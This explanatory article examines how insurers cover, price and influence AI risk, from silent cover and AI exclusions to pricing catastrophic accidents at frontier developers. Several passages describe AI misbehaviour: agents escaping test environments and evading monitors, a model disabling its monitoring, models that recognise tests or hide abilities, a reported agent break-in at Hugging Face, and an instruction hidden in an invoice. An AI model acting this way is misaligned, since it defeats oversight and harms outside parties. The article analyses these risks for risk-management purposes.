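Most insurance for AI losses comes from ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. If a shop's chatbot libels a competitor, the shop's general liability policy may pay because nothing in it excludes the claim. Insurers call this silent cover. AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents under silent cover, mostly in cyber, directors' and officers', general liability and technology policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability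 as agent risks multiply*.

Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Aon, which also earns money from selling insurance, gives a similar figure for AI risks in general. Whatever the exact share, nobody examines the AI before providing silent cover. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks.

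Insurers are now getting permission to remove this cover. Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American business insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Suppose a heating shop's chatbot injures a customer by telling him to block an air vent, and also accuses a rival shop of selling stolen goods. Under Verisk's form CG 40 47, the shop's insurer would pay for neither, because the form excludes both physical injury and "advertising injury", which includes libel. Form CG 40 48 excludes only advertising injury, so the insurer would still pay for the customer's injury. W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, has proposed a broader exclusion for any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

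Hunton cites 2,369 filed exclusions across 49 states, an average of about 48 per state. Far fewer companies are involved, because insurers file separately in each state and large groups file through several subsidiaries. CSIS says that more than 60 companies filed in 2026 and that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests.

AIG, one of the largest insurers to file, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Hunton describes the rollout so far as limited and thinks customers should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber or professional services losses, that an insurer could apply to an AI claim. The filings are better evidence of insurers' concerns than of how much cover they have withdrawn.

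Insurers most fear a single fault in a widely used model. A fault in one shop's chatbot produces one claim, but a fault in the underlying model could produce claims from thousands of businesses in the same week. Spreading policies across shops, hospitals and law firms gives an insurer little protection if they all use the same model.

In October 2026, Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, asked leading insurers not to exclude AI from coverage. Nick Studer, who heads its broking business, wrote to them that doing so would be a "backward step" that increased uncertainty and disputes, according to Hindustan Times. Marsh will recommend that clients switch to another insurer if theirs imposes AI exclusions. Studer accepted that insurers, brokers and customers need to work together on the new risks that AI agents create.

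Marsh represents insurance buyers, so its position is unsurprising, and its size gives the threat some force. If it succeeds, businesses will keep their cover, but their insurers will still cover AI that nobody has examined. If exclusions spread instead, some businesses will turn to a firm such as Armilla that tests the AI first, and others will go without cover.

### Cyber policies and AI agents

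Cyber insurers have a different problem, because they designed their policies mainly for break-ins. Suppose the medical supplies distributor from the previous section gives an AI agent a login to tidy the stock records, and the agent deletes them. Nobody broke in, since the agent used its own login. The policy may also cover mistakes by a "user", but that word might mean only an employee or contractor. CSIS reports that a review of the summer's agent incidents, with input from about 700 heads of security, advised them to check how their policies define "user".

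Some insurers are dividing the risk between two policies. Chaucer's cyber policy covers break-ins, ransomware and system failures, while a separate Armilla policy covers the behaviour of AI models and agents when there has been no cyber event, according to Reinsurance News. The distributor would claim for its stock records under the Armilla policy. The case is harder if a criminal hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent obeys it by sending him customer records, because this is both an attack and a failure by the AI. Chaucer and Armilla coordinate their policies to reduce such uncertainty, whereas two unrelated insurers might each say the other should pay.

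Other insurers cover AI losses under the cyber policy but pay less for them. Agent Insured says Beazley and QBE cap AI payouts at about 10 per cent of the policy limit. With that cap, the distributor's $10 million policy would pay at most about $1 million for a loss involving AI. Verisk, which already has exclusions for generative AI, is considering others for AI agents.

A few brokers and insurers are adding cover for AI failures. The broker Founder Shield includes "AI malfunction" in policies for professional firms, and for a higher price the cover can extend to mistakes such as an AI agent ordering too much stock. Armilla's Phil Dawson told Newsmax that one property company tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee but had to buy a special policy.

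Most of this rewording settles who pays after an accident and gives insurers no new way to examine the agent beforehand. Beazley's underwriters ask standard questions about how a company governs its AI, and make the answers a condition of cover. But a questionnaire could miss a badly configured agent, just as one missed the distributor's forgotten account.

### Whether an insurer has examined a frontier developer

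Insurers sell specialist policies to the largest AI companies, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. The article doesn't name a frontier developer whose models an insurer has tested. No insurer appears to have publicly described examining a frontier developer's unreleased models, its defences against theft, or how it trains its models. OpenAI's insurers presumably asked about some of these things before covering it, but the questions and answers are private.

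Two existing products are open to companies that build their own models. Munich Re's aiSure is available to a model's designer, but it measures whether the model does a particular job accurately. A model could meet that target and still help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Since October 2024, AXA XL has offered an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop or run their own generative models. It covers corrupted training data, infringement of usage rights, and breaches of the EU's AI Act. CSIS argues that these companies are easier to insure because an underwriter can check where the training data came from and how the company tested the model. CSIS does not say that AXA XL has made these checks at a frontier developer.

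AIUC has said it wants to go further. In Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Kvist describes his work as underwriting frontier AI systems, but in the longer interview he and Dattani presented this as a later stage. AIUC would begin with agents whose mistakes might cost millions of dollars, win the insurers' confidence, and eventually cover risks in the tens of billions. Dattani thought the same method of checking a company's policies, safeguards and test results would work for frontier developers. AIUC's own report suggests that catastrophic risks will need separate arrangements, possibly including a mutual owned by the developers. AIUC-1 would also need a new section or a much stronger version of an existing one.

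AIUC-1's existing section on harm to society has only two requirements, one on cyberattacks and one on catastrophic misuse. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises both as a duty to "implement or document guardrails". Zeltser warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the section's controls. Kvist said these requirements caused the most disagreement when AIUC wrote the standard, because companies buying a customer service agent did not worry much about them. That low priority is reasonable for a refund agent, but for a frontier developer it would mean the weakest testing for the risks that could do the most harm.

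Insurers also have trouble judging the most capable models from outside. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected users because it was so good at finding security flaws. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions and public tests that have become too easy for the best models leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". To test a restricted model, an insurer would have to get access directly from the developer.

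A developer could take a smaller step now by seeking an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its own products. Kvist pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is already an agent much like those AIUC certifies. But the testers would attack the version that customers use, with its safeguards on. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test with their safeguards off, so a certificate for OpenAI's public products would not have covered them.

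## How an insurer would price a frontier developer's risk

After a frontier developer lets an insurer examine its unreleased models, its defences against theft and its record of incidents, the insurer has to turn its findings into a yearly price. That price also depends on other things, so outsiders can't reliably infer the insurer's opinion of the developer from it.

### The parts of a premium

A premium has to cover the losses the insurer expects, the cost of keeping enough money ready to pay them, and the insurer's expenses. In the simplest case, an accident costs the insurer either the full policy limit or nothing, and the premium is:

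P = (pL + rC) ÷ (1 − e)

- P is the yearly premium.
- p is the chance, in any one year, of an accident that costs the full limit.
- L is the policy limit.
- C is the capital the insurer holds so that it can pay.
- r is the yearly return investors require on that capital, beyond what it earns in safe investments.
- e is the share of the premium that goes on expenses such as staff, brokers and testing.

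The term pL is the insurer's average yearly loss. Dividing by 1 − e makes the premium large enough to cover losses and capital after expenses.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer pays $40 million a year for $500 million of cover. The insurer holds the full $500 million as capital, and expenses take 10 per cent of the premium, which leaves $36 million. If investors require a return of 5 per cent, the capital costs $25 million and the other $11 million is for expected losses. The premium then implies that the insurer puts the chance of a full-limit accident at 2.2 per cent a year, or about one every 45 years. If investors require 7 per cent, the capital costs $35 million and only $1 million is left, so the same premium implies a chance of 0.2 per cent a year, or one accident every 500 years.

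The amount of capital matters as much as the return on it. An insurer with many unrelated policies might decide that $250 million is enough to stand behind this one. All four rows below produce a premium of $40 million:

| Capital held | Return required | Cost of capital | Left for expected losses | Implied yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 7% | $35 million | $1 million | 0.2% |
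| $500 million | 5% | $25 million | $11 million | 2.2% |
| $250 million | 7% | $17.5 million | $18.5 million | 3.7% |
| $250 million | 5% | $12.5 million | $23.5 million | 4.7% |

An outsider who knows only the premium and the limit therefore cannot tell whether the insurer thinks the developer is very safe or more than twenty times as dangerous. The outsider can only work out a ceiling on the insurer's estimate, because even if capital cost nothing, a $36 million premium would cover a yearly chance of a loss of at most 7.2 per cent. Even that ceiling fails if the insurer is selling at a loss, which is possible in a new market. Trout expects insurers competing for market share, and for the loss data that comes with it, to push AI premiums down.

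A change in the premium is no easier to interpret. Suppose it rises to $45 million at renewal. If investors want a 5 per cent return, the insurer now puts the chance of an accident at 3.1 per cent instead of 2.2 per cent. But the insurer would charge the same $45 million if its opinion of the developer had not changed and investors, perhaps after a bad hurricane season, wanted a 5.9 per cent return.

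Comparing two developers' premiums works better. If one insurer sells both developers $500 million of cover in the same month, its expenses and cost of capital should be about the same for each. A premium $10 million higher for one developer would mean the insurer thinks that developer is 1.8 percentage points a year more likely to have a full-limit accident. Outsiders would need to know both premiums and assume that neither developer had bargained harder. The insurer could more simply publish its estimate of p, but it would have a reason to publish a low one if it wanted to keep its customer.

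### Why the quotes are so high

Trout puts the premium for catastrophic AI cover at about 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for a typical cyber policy and 0.3 to 3 per cent for technology firms' professional errors cover. The AI range is a rough guide based only on his conversations with insurers, but it would make AI cover at least twelve times as expensive as a typical cyber policy.

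Much of that gap could come from the cost of capital rather than a belief that AI developers are so much more dangerous. The medical supplies distributor that wanted $10 million of cyber cover would pay at most $50,000 at the usual rates. If the insurer had to hold the full $10 million for this one customer, and investors wanted a 5 per cent return, the capital alone would cost $500,000 a year. The insurer can charge far less because it has thousands of customers and expects only a few to claim in the same year, so it needs to hold only a little capital for each policy.

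An insurer of frontier developers would have perhaps six customers. It could not count on good years at some to offset a bad year at another, particularly if all six train their models in similar ways and share the same weaknesses. It would therefore have to hold capital close to the full policy limit for each.

On that assumption, with a 5 per cent return and 10 per cent expenses, a premium of 6 per cent of the limit implies a 0.4 per cent chance of an accident each year, and a premium of 10 per cent implies a 4 per cent chance. So the insurers Trout spoke to may have disagreed tenfold about the chance of an accident, even though the prices they gave him look fairly close.

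### Pricing from claims and pricing from causes

Someone still has to estimate p. Cyber insurers estimate it from past claims, which requires many similar customers and a future that resembles the past. Neither condition holds for frontier developers.

The alternative is to model how an accident would happen. Insurers already do this for natural disasters, because the worst hurricane on record is a poor guide to the worst one possible. Verisk's *Modeling Insured Catastrophe Losses* (2026) puts the average yearly insured loss from natural catastrophes at $171 billion. Verisk, which sells these models, says its modellers work out what is physically possible and then narrow this down to what is probable, rather than extrapolating from past claims. Its first published estimate, in 2012, was $59 billion. Part of the increase comes from adding more than 20 countries and from better methods, so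 even a mature model's estimates can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the weather.

A model of this kind for a frontier developer would break an accident into steps. The figures here are invented, and the accident is an AI agent that escapes from an internal test and damages other companies' computers:

| Step | Assumed figure | Events left per year |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs tests in which an agent could do serious harm if it got out | 10,000 a year | 10,000 |
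| The agent tries to get out | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| The test environment fails to contain it | 1 in 20 | 1 |
| Monitors and staff fail to stop it in time | 1 in 5 | 0.2 |
| The damage reaches $500 million | 1 in 10 | 0.02 |

The result is one full-limit accident every 50 years, or a 2 per cent chance each year, close to the rate implied by the first reading of the $40 million premium. The insurer can also use this calculation to see which precautions matter. Halving the number of escapes would halve the risk, and so would halving the monitors' response time, if that also halved their failures.

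But errors multiply as well. If each of the last four figures could be twice as high or half as high, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.1 per cent to 32 per cent. The steps may also depend on each other, since an agent able to escape the test environment is probably better than average at avoiding the monitors. If monitoring fails half the time against such agents, instead of one time in five, the yearly chance rises from 2 to 5 per cent.

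Hurricane modellers have the same two problems, but they can draw on physics and a long record of storms. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and colleagues, acknowledges that frontier AI still lacks sophisticated risk modelling, which their company is trying to build.

### What clean tests can prove

Tests can supply some of the figures in the table. Suppose a system fails in a fraction q of all trials, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance that n trials in a row are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians often ask which value of q would make that luck as rare as 5 per cent, and the answer is approximately:

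q = 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails in fewer than 3 trials in 1,000. ElevenLabs' voice agents went through 5,835 tests. Nobody has claimed that they passed every one, but even if they had, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,945, and a company handling a million calls a year could have about 500 failures.

Breaking an accident into steps, as the formula does, lets an insurer test some of the steps separately. In the example, the chance that any one test run leads to a $500 million accident is 2 in a million. To confirm directly that the chance is no higher, an insurer would need 1.5 million runs without such an accident, or 150 years of the developer's testing. To confirm that fewer than 1 in 20 escape attempts from the test environment succeed, it needs only 60 attempts that all fail, which it could arrange in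 a week. It can't test the last step, how often the damage reaches $500 million, because that would mean letting an agent loose.

An accident-free history is even weaker evidence than a clean test. To separate the two readings of the $40 million premium, an insurer would need about 135 accident-free years to rule out a yearly chance of an accident above 2.2 per cent, and 1,500 to rule out one above 0.2 per cent. Six developers together would accumulate 135 years in a little over two decades, and by then they would have replaced their models many times.

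The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions match those of real use. If 5,000 clean tests are really 50 different attacks with 100 small variations each, the insurer may have learned little more than it would from 50 tests, and the bound is 6 per cent instead of 0.06 per cent. Clean results from a model with its safeguards on don't show how the same model would behave in an internal test with its safeguards off. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that open-ended testing cannot fully reveal the risks of a system that conceals its abilities.

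### Writing the accident before it happens

Tests can only measure dangers that someone thought to test for. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors call their remedy "dark speculation". One group of people writes detailed stories about accidents that have never happened, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. The process runs in rounds:

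1. The writers produce a scenario, with a sequence of events, people or AI systems that act in it, and enough detail for somebody to estimate the damage.
2. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and the average loss when it does.
3. The organisers combine these estimates with what is known from real accidents, and publish the scenario along with the new total.
4. The writers start on another scenario.

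To calculate the expected yearly loss, underwriters multiply each scenario's yearly frequency by its average loss and add up the results. A scenario that they expect to happen once in 200 years and cost $10 billion adds $50 million a year to the total. In the paper's model, an analyst who does not go through this exercise may still think of the scenario. If the chance of that is 40 per cent, the analyst will underestimate the expected loss by $30 million a year on average.

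That result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that underwriters' errors are random and so cancel out on average. No accident has occurred that could be used to check their estimates. If all the underwriters share a mistake, such as underestimating what AI agents can do, further scenarios will not correct it.

Separating the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their frequency is the more useful idea. Someone who has spent a month writing about an engineered plague may come to think it is likely, while an underwriter who reads the scenario fresh can give it a frequency close to zero. But an underwriter who knows little about AI may dismiss a scenario that its writers had good reason to include.

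Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their model treats accidents as independent, while real attacks tend to cluster after somebody discovers a new method. People who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the ones nobody has imagined. A misaligned AI system might also deliberately choose a method that the published scenarios leave out, so some scenarios should stay secret. An insurer's confidential file would be a natural place to keep those, although underwriters at rival firms could not then learn from them.

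### The terrorism exercise

The American government already runs something similar. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the Treasury shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. In an annual "data call", the Treasury writes a new attack scenario and insurers estimate what it would cost them. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 except for the smallest insurers, and more than 90 per cent respond. A contractor collects the answers and passes them to the Treasury in aggregated and anonymous form, so no insurer has to reveal its weaknesses to competitors. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying the data call for AI.

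One of the scenarios is a car bomb in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of caesium-137, a radioactive material. The blast spreads the caesium over everything within 200 metres, and a light wind carries it about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The Treasury specifies the street corner and the neighbourhoods that border the contaminated area. Each insurer looks up its customers there and estimates the property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs.

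The insurer then works out who would pay. Under the 2025 terms, given in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its eligible premiums from the previous year. The government pays 80 per cent of losses above that, provided that the whole industry's losses exceed $200 million. Suppose the Atlanta bomb would cost an insurer with $2 billion of eligible premiums $1.4 billion. The insurer pays the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, a total of $600 million, and the government pays the other $800 million. If a $600 million loss would ruin the insurer, it has too many customers in central Atlanta.

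The programme caps combined payments by the government and insurers at $100 billion a year. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses.

In the 2026 scenario, which is closer to AI, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

### An AI scenario with numbers

A scenario for a frontier developer might go like this, again with invented figures. An agent escapes from an internal test using a stolen login and corrupts the records system that 300 hospitals rent from one software company. The company takes six days to restore it. Each hospital loses $1 million a day and spends another $1 million rebuilding its records. Together the hospitals lose $2.1 billion, and they sue.

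If the courts make the developer pay even a quarter of this, the bill is $525 million and the insurer owes its full $500 million limit. Once a scenario is clearly large enough to use up the policy, a better estimate of the damage doesn't change the price. The price then depends only on how often the scenario is likely to happen, which is much harder to agree on than the damage.

Suppose three underwriters read the hospital scenario, and each assumes that the developer would lose in court. With $500 million of capital, a 5 per cent return and 10 per cent expenses, they would charge these premiums for this scenario alone:

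| Underwriter's estimate | Expected yearly loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 years | $10 million | $38.9 million |
| Once in 200 years | $2.5 million | $30.6 million |
| Once in 1,000 years | $0.5 million | $28.3 million |

They disagree twentyfold about the danger and by little more than a third about the price, because most of the premium pays for capital.

The Treasury's terrorism exercise asks insurers for losses but not probabilities, and the process in *Dark Speculation* needs both. If the exercise were copied unchanged for AI, an insurer deciding whether to cover a frontier developer would learn how bad an accident could be but would still have to guess how often to expect one.

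The loss estimates would be more useful to everyone else. Insurers that cover the 300 hospitals may not have realised that the hospitals all depend on one software company, just as a property insurer may not have noticed how many of its customers are in central Atlanta.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI catastrophes could be global and could trigger one another, so a workable exercise might look very different from the present one. But they argue that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in late 2001, and that insurers already estimate the costs of cyberattacks and epidemics whatever the cause. FDD (2026) argued in a comment to the Treasury that the terrorism programme was not designed for cyber risk, and that the government should set up a separate programme to reinsure it. That objection is about who pays for losses, and would not prevent the Treasury from asking insurers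 to estimate them.

### Four records of pricing the unfamiliar

Insurers' record with other new risks is partial evidence of how well they would price this one. Trout reviews how they have handled cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, all of which were once new to them. He concludes that insurers cope with "known unknowns", which are risks they recognise but cannot measure well, but fail badly with "unknown unknowns", which they never considered.

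In cyber insurance, loss ratios have mostly stayed on target. Premiums barely moved after the NotPetya attack, or after a faulty update by the security firm CrowdStrike cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion in 2024. Insurers agree less about the worst case. Insurance Journal reported in 2019 that a study put the industry's 1-in-100-year loss, the amount that a year's claims have a 1 per cent chance of exceeding, at $14.6 billion. Trout's collection of estimates includes one from 2023 of $30 billion for a 1-in-250-year loss in the United States alone. He thinks such estimates differ by no more than about ten times once they measure the same thing, but insurers would find that much uncertainty very hard to price.

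Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well because they had modelled epidemics for years and their regulators required them to hold capital for one. Insurers that covered lost business did badly because they had not expected long lockdowns, and some had believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

Trout regards nuclear insurance as the best example of pricing a rare disaster. A 1981 study worked backwards from the premiums, as an outsider might with an AI developer, and found that insurers were pricing for one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years. The latest official report at the time put the chance at one in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. (Trout calls the gap two orders of magnitude, but it is fifty times.)

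This is the strongest evidence in favour of insurers, but it has two weaknesses. The Three Mile Island accident happened between the official report (1975) and the study of premiums (1981), so insurers may have had a warning that was not available when the report was written. The result also depends on how much of the premium the study assigned to capital and expenses. If it assigned too little, insurers were less pessimistic than they appeared.

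Insurers' record of pricing terrorism is the worst. Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, more than any earlier event had cost insurers. Afterwards they excluded terrorism or charged heavily for it, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275 times. Firms that model terrorism risk have since appeared, and underwriters distrust their models but prefer them to having none.

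Trout's distinction is useful, but it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. Before 2001, terrorists had already caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars in the United States and elsewhere, and insurers knew of the danger but charged nothing for it. Life insurers knew that pandemics were a danger, while other insurers, perhaps sometimes in the same insurance group, were surprised by one. In both cases somebody had foreseen the danger, but the people setting the price had not taken it into account.

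Profits are also a weak test of pricing. An insurer that covers a rare disaster makes money in every year without one, whether it charges far too much or far too little. If the disaster happens, policy limits and exclusions reduce the insurer's losses.

For frontier AI, this suggests that insurers could put some kind of price on dangers that have already been identified, such as an escaped agent or help with a biological weapon, but would probably miss others. Trout proposes that the law require insurers of AI developers to search regularly for new threats, in a process similar to the terrorism exercise.

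### A price that goes out of date

Another objection is that a developer's models change faster than its insurance policy. Suppose an insurer examines a model in December and prices a one-year policy on a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of an accident. In May the developer replaces the model with a more capable one that has a 1 per cent yearly chance, and in September with another that has a 5 per cent chance. The average over the year is about 2 per cent, ten times the chance the insurer used to set the price.

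Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price the risk of each company's technology, but notes that a government agency would struggle too, because most of the expertise is in the industry. He argues, as he does for cyber insurance, that even a crude premium discourages reckless growth. The premium can depend on things insurers can easily check, such as the scale of the developer's operations and the sectors that use its products. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers would set premiums this way. Trout thinks competition is pushing developers to release models faster and more widely than is good for society, and that a charge on growth would counteract that pressure.

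In the earlier example, the developer ran 10,000 risky tests a year. If the insurer based the whole $40 million premium on that number, each test would cost the developer $4,000, and doubling the number of tests would raise the premium to $80 million. This would give the developer a reason to drop its least useful tests, even if the insurer understood nothing about the developer's models. The insurer could bill monthly as the number of tests rose, instead of waiting until renewal to adjust the premium.

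The reply is sound for dangers that grow with the amount of activity, but weaker for dangers that come from what a model can do. A developer could train one much more capable model, test it fewer times than the last, and pay a lower premium. Sales are an even worse measure, because a model that only the developer's own staff use brings in no revenue. Charging by computing power would catch a large training run, but it would also charge a developer for the computing power it uses for safety research.

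## Whether an insurer can make a developer change its conduct

An insurer can reduce risk only if the developer responds to the price of its cover or to something else the insurer can do. Suppose the insurer of the developer that pays $40 million a year for $500 million of cover learns that the developer tests AI agents with their safeguards off on machines that can reach the internet. The insurer wants the developer to move those tests to isolated machines, which would cost $30 million and delay the next model by a month.

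### From advice to refusal

The insurer's mildest option is to give advice. Its engineers can recommend running AI agents on isolated machines, but the developer can ignore the advice, since its own staff probably know more about agents. The advice would carry more weight if the insurer covered several developers and had seen the same arrangement go wrong at another.

A discount gives the developer some financial reason to follow the insurer's advice. Taking 20 per cent off the premium saves the developer $8 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi. A developer of that size takes in $8 million in about an hour, so it won't spend $30 million and lose a month to get the discount.

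The insurer can instead make isolated machines a condition of cover. Its engineers might also want to watch the tests. Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* suggests that monitoring could become a minimum requirement, as multi-factor authentication did in cyber insurance. A company without it would have to bear more of each loss, accept a lower limit or go uninsured. For a frontier developer, monitoring could mean sending the insurer logs of what its agents do and of every change to its models.

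The policy can also require the developer to report incidents, for example within three days of any agent leaving its test environment, even if nobody has complained. The insurer would hear about a problem months before renewal. But each report might raise the next premium and help somebody sue, so the clause needs a penalty, such as losing cover for any accident that results from an unreported escape.

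An insurer that learns of a danger may be able to suspend cover until the developer removes the danger. Standard American boiler policies let the insurer's representative do this on the spot. Suspension can take effect during the policy year, but the developer can still continue its tests without cover. If it does and an agent corrupts a hospital's records, the hospital has no insurer to claim from.

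An insurer that refuses to renew can also leave a developer without cover for past accidents. David Halbreich, the policyholders' lawyer, told Help Net Security that directors' and officers' (D&O) policies and professional liability policies are typically "claims-made", meaning that they cover claims brought during the policy period. If the agent corrupts the records in October, the policy ends in December and the hospital sues in February, the old insurer owes nothing unless the developer bought an extension for late claims. A new insurer may exclude anything that happened before its own policy began. A developer with several unreported accidents would therefore have good reason to fear losing its insurer.

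The largest sum is at stake when the insurer refuses to pay a claim. The refusal comes after the accident, so it can make the developer more careful only if its managers feared it beforehand. If Trout is right that confident founders neglect unlikely disasters, they will also neglect the chance that an insurer won't pay for one.

### Sacks's threat to executives

Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks suggested an insurer could sometimes deny directors' and officers' (D&O) cover over a safety issue that staff had reported internally under the September 2026 safety accord. Unlike the other measures, this threatens the executives personally.

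He did not spell out how, but it might happen like this. A safety team reports that a model keeps switching off its monitoring. The executives do nothing, and when they renew the D&O policy they tell the insurer that they know of no serious safety problem. The model then causes an accident, the share price falls and shareholders sue. The insurer finds the report and refuses to pay because the executives gave a false answer.

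Companies usually pay their executives' legal costs, so executives would be most at risk if the company were insolvent or the law stopped it from paying. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, does not let a company pay for settlements of lawsuits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Some executives could therefore lose their own money, which might worry them more than a $500 million loss to a company with billions in the bank.

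The threat has two weaknesses. Under the wording that Halbreich recommends to policyholders, a false statement affects cover only for the people responsible for it, so most of the board might keep theirs. Insurers may also remove the cover that Sacks wants to put at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that major insurers have asked regulators to approve D&O exclusions for any claim that results from the use of AI. An executive whose policy already excludes AI claims can't lose that cover by ignoring the safety report.

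Sacks has been reluctant to see a larger role for government. He told CBS News in September 2026 that fears of AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe. His insurance idea fits that view because it needs no new regulator. But it needs D&O insurers to look for safety reports, and in the past they have done little to monitor their customers between renewals.

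### Whether a rich developer needs the insurer

All these measures depend on the developer wanting to keep its cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Insurers had refused broader cover, partly because they feared very large jury awards. OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance, paying claims out of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, about 200 times the amount of its insurance. Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement.

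Anthropic is now much richer. Its 2026 stock market filing, which thezvi quotes, lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June. A $500 million policy equals less than 0.4 per cent of that total. The company isn't free to spend it all on claims, because it has agreed to buy around $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi also quotes. Still, it could pay for a $500 million accident without an insurer.

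A rich developer most needs insurance against the largest accidents, such as one costing $50 billion, but insurers have the least to offer for these. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The shortage weakens insurers' position in any argument with developers about safety.

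A developer may want a policy for other reasons, such as reassuring investors or a large customer. Lenders could also insist on one. Trout writes that major construction projects stalled after the attacks of September 2001 because insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which bank loans often required. If the companies that lend money or rent computing power to developers demanded liability insurance, a developer would find an insurer's refusal much harder to ignore.

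A developer might satisfy customers' insurance requirements with a captive, an insurance subsidiary that it owns. For example, it could put $500 million into the captive and pay it premiums. If a hospital then won a $300 million claim against the developer, the captive would pay, and the group as a whole would be $300 million poorer. The developer could show a customer an insurance certificate even though no outside underwriter had questioned its engineers and nobody outside the group had money at stake. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks.

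A captive insurer sets money aside for victims, and it creates almost no moral hazard because the developer still bears its own losses. If it buys reinsurance, the reinsurer can also ask questions. But a captive answers to its parent, the developer. Trout points out that if the parent wants to take more risk than the market thinks wise, the captive will probably agree and accept a lower credit rating, since it doesn't need to attract other customers.

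### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's model of insurance starts from an efficient level of care, where spending one more dollar on precautions would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. It then asks how far a real company falls short of that level, with and without insurance. Suppose, using invented figures, that the efficient amount for a developer to spend on containing its agents is $100 million a year:

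- Without insurance, it spends $60 million, because it is racing its rivals and could not pay for the worst accidents anyway.
- With insurance and an insurer that asks for nothing, it relaxes and spends $45 million.
- With an insurer that inspects it and sets conditions, it spends $80 million.

The cover itself reduces the developer's spending on care by $15 million, but the inspecting insurer raises it by $35 million, so the public gains $20 million of care. If the insurer's demands had added only $5 million, the developer would spend $50 million, which is $10 million less than without insurance, and the public would be worse off. If the developer had already been spending $95 million without insurance, even a strict insurer could have added little.

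Trout uses the model to find where the shortfall is likely to be large and where insurers are likely to make an effort, but he does not quantify any of this.

He expects the largest shortfall in catastrophic non-product accidents, which harm outsiders through a firm's operations rather than through something it sold. As in Weil's argument about strangers, the victims of a model that escapes during testing are not customers, so they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

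The studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites fit this pattern. They suggest that cover for small, frequent pollution has sometimes increased harm or barely reduced it, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks has reduced it. This is better evidence than the history of fire insurance, because the researchers were looking for the effect of insurance itself. But underground tanks are much alike and inspectors know why they leak, whereas insurers know much less about how to stop a new AI model from escaping.

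Insurers' effort depends partly on the size of the policy. People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Competition can discourage this effort. If one insurer spends $10 million learning how to contain AI agents and teaches its customers, a rival that spent nothing can offer those safer customers a lower premium. Trout cites evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

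### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

No law in force appears to require a frontier developer to insure against the harm its models do to outsiders. Weil wants one, and points out that nearly every American state already requires car owners to carry liability insurance. Trout also wants one, but argues that a badly designed requirement would achieve almost nothing. He contrasts two designs:

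| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers, and companies that deploy AI | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small product accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers can't exclude dangers such as failures of critical infrastructure or help with biological weapons |
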